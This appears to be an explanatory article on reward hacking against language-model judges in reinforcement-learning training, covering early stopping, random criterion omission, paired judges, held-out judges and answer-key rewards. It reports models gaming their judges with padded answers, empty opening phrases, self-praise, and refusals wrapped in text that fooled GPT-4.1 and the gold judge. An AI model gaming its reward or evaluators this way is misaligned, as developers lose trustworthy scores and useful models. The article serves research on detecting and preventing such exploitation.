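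While the first of these scores fell from 31% to 28%, GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. A developer who saw only the cheap judge's scores would have kept training. By the end of the science run, every answer reached the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and lists of placeholders.

As in the 2022 experiment, scores peaked later and higher with the better judge. However, the formula from that experiment is a poor guide to how quickly scores fall. In the 2022 runs without a KL penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If it had done so in Mahmoud and colleagues' run with GPT-4o-mini, the model would have lost 57% of its gain by step 450, but it lost 25%. That run had a small KL penalty, which may explain some of the difference. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

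### Stopping at the peak

Early stopping is simple and effective when the developer has outside scores. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the outside score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Keeping the best checkpoint would have given a score 17 points above that later average, or slightly less after allowing for luck in the peak score.

Yang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which resembles changing judges. At each step, a program randomly leaves out some criteria when it computes the reward, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, with no extra judge calls. Leaving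 out near-duplicate criteria as a group helped further.

Random omission slows overoptimisation but doesn't stop it. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21 points without the method, and the peak rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%. Stopping training at the peak helped more. Random omission makes most sense as a precaution for developers who can rarely get an outside score and may miss the peak.

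Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at that point gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its best, while stopping where the training judge's score was highest gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. These differences are small because the panel's scores had mostly levelled off by then. The signal can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric it was given.

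### A good judge with a bad rubric

GPT-OSS-120B applied its rubrics fairly accurately and the outside HealthBench score did not fall, but a further test casts doubt on whether the training succeeded. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded them with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric.

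On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. This happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long as the original model's. HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on things to include, so its steady score is weak evidence that the answers were better.

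The wording of the second test may partly explain the size of the reversal. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it also favours the original model's style. Overall quality fell less with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge than with GPT-4o-mini, so the better judge did help.

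Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding criteria for errors and padding. Developers can do part of this before training by imagining the worst answer that would still get full marks.

### Rules against known flaws

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up writing only opening phrases, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, and the judge kept rewarding them. The judge had 72 billion weights and compared every answer with a reference solution, so neither a large judge nor a reference solution is enough protection. The remedy was to fine-tune new judges on data that included such empty answers. A rule that gives no reward without a final answer would also have blocked this trick, with almost no extra computation.

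Length is the other flaw developers know to look for, which is why How2Judge needed a separate length reward. Correcting for length leaves the other flaws in place. In the 2024 work on direct alignment, a length correction didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a reward to see how soon a model would exploit them. The reward was the score from a 27-billion-parameter judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a few hundred steps without exploitation don't show that a judge is safe.

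The model found a flaw in the proxy sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Rewarding real success then makes the feature more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus for it. This explanation is plausible but rests on six cases. Developers could use it to choose which surface features to watch, by checking which ones go with high scores in the first few dozen training steps.

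The damage also varied. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, so a model can still improve when it exploits its judge, though by less. A bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

### Using several judges

Since different judges have different flaws, a developer can reward only outputs that two judges both accept. If two judges each had How2Judge's error rates and their mistakes were independent, together they would accept 4% of bad procedures instead of 20%, and 66% of good ones instead of 81%. In the opening example, training until the one judge accepted everything brought the true pass rate to 63%, and training until both judges did would bring it to 87%.

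The benefit shrinks quickly if the judges share flaws. If half of the bad procedures that each judge accepts fool both for the same reason, the figure is only 71%, and training will concentrate on those procedures. The extra judge also doubles the cost of judging. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in their 2024 paper *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

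### When the outside judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 design with language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours.

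The judges that gave a score immediately all led to severe overoptimisation. Most of the trained models reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall, and neither did giving the largest judge rubrics written by the gold judge.

Models trained on scores from judges that wrote out their reasoning first kept scoring higher with the gold judge, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, but at least one of these models had learned to exploit the judges. In the 100 examples the researchers checked, it consistently refused the task and surrounded the refusal with text that led judges to rate the refusal as the right response. The gold judge continued to reward these outputs even after several attempts to rewrite its instructions to prevent this.

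This eight-billion-weight model also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred it to the comparison model about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Fooling two much stronger models in this way is adversarial Goodhart, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had thought the models of 2022 were incapable of.

Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict these problems. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-weight judge with rubrics scored 89.7 and an eight-billion-weight reasoning judge scored 89.3. Gold scores fell in training with the first and rose with the second, but neither produced a model worth using. The reasoning judge also used a lot of compute, writing about 980 tokens per verdict. Running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as the training itself.

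### A judge kept out of training

A periodic score from an outside judge is still the best general alarm, because it catches errors that the training judge makes and the outside judge doesn't. Its cost depends on how often the developer uses it. If each training step needs 1,000 cheap verdicts and the outside judge costs 20 times as much per verdict, having it score 500 answers every 20 steps adds 50% to the cost of judging. Doing so every 100 steps adds 10%.

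Five hundred answers are enough to detect a serious fall in the outside score. If two checkpoints get different verdicts on 10% of the same 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. A test of that size would clearly detect the 21-point fall in the science run but would only just detect the 3-point fall in the medical one. Developers can test infrequently at first, then more often once the training judge's score rises and the outside score doesn't.

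They should also read some outputs at each test. Reading 100 answers takes an hour or two and would have exposed the refusals that two strong judges rewarded. A sudden change, such as a jump in answer length or a steep rise in score after a long period of slow growth, is a good reason to read more.

The developer has to keep the outside judge's scores out of the reward. Otherwise the model can learn to exploit that judge too, and the developer will need another one. Training a model against a safety monitor can likewise make the monitor less informative.

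### Rewards with an answer key

The surest way to keep a model from exploiting a learned judge is to check results with a program instead, where that is possible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in 2025 when training its R1 model to reason, rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and code that passed tests. It said it avoided neural reward models because a model may exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. It still used reward models for general helpfulness, where no answer key exists.

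Many tasks fall between these cases because their result can be checked but only a judge can assess the process. When the claim checker of Roy Dipta and colleagues is trained, for example, a program compares its final verdict with the known label, and a judge assesses the questions that led to that verdict. The label comparison keeps the training tied to the real task, which is probably one reason the checker's accuracy held up on labelled benchmarks even with very small judges.

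The rest of its reward also makes cheating harder. When the researchers asked a judge to rate each question's relevance, nearly every question got about 0.9, including irrelevant ones. They instead left out each answer in turn and reduced the reward for any question that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They also multiplied the judge's three scores for each question, one of which measured whether the answer was faithful. If the scores were added, a model could make up for an unfaithful answer by doing well on the other two, but when they are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the product zero.
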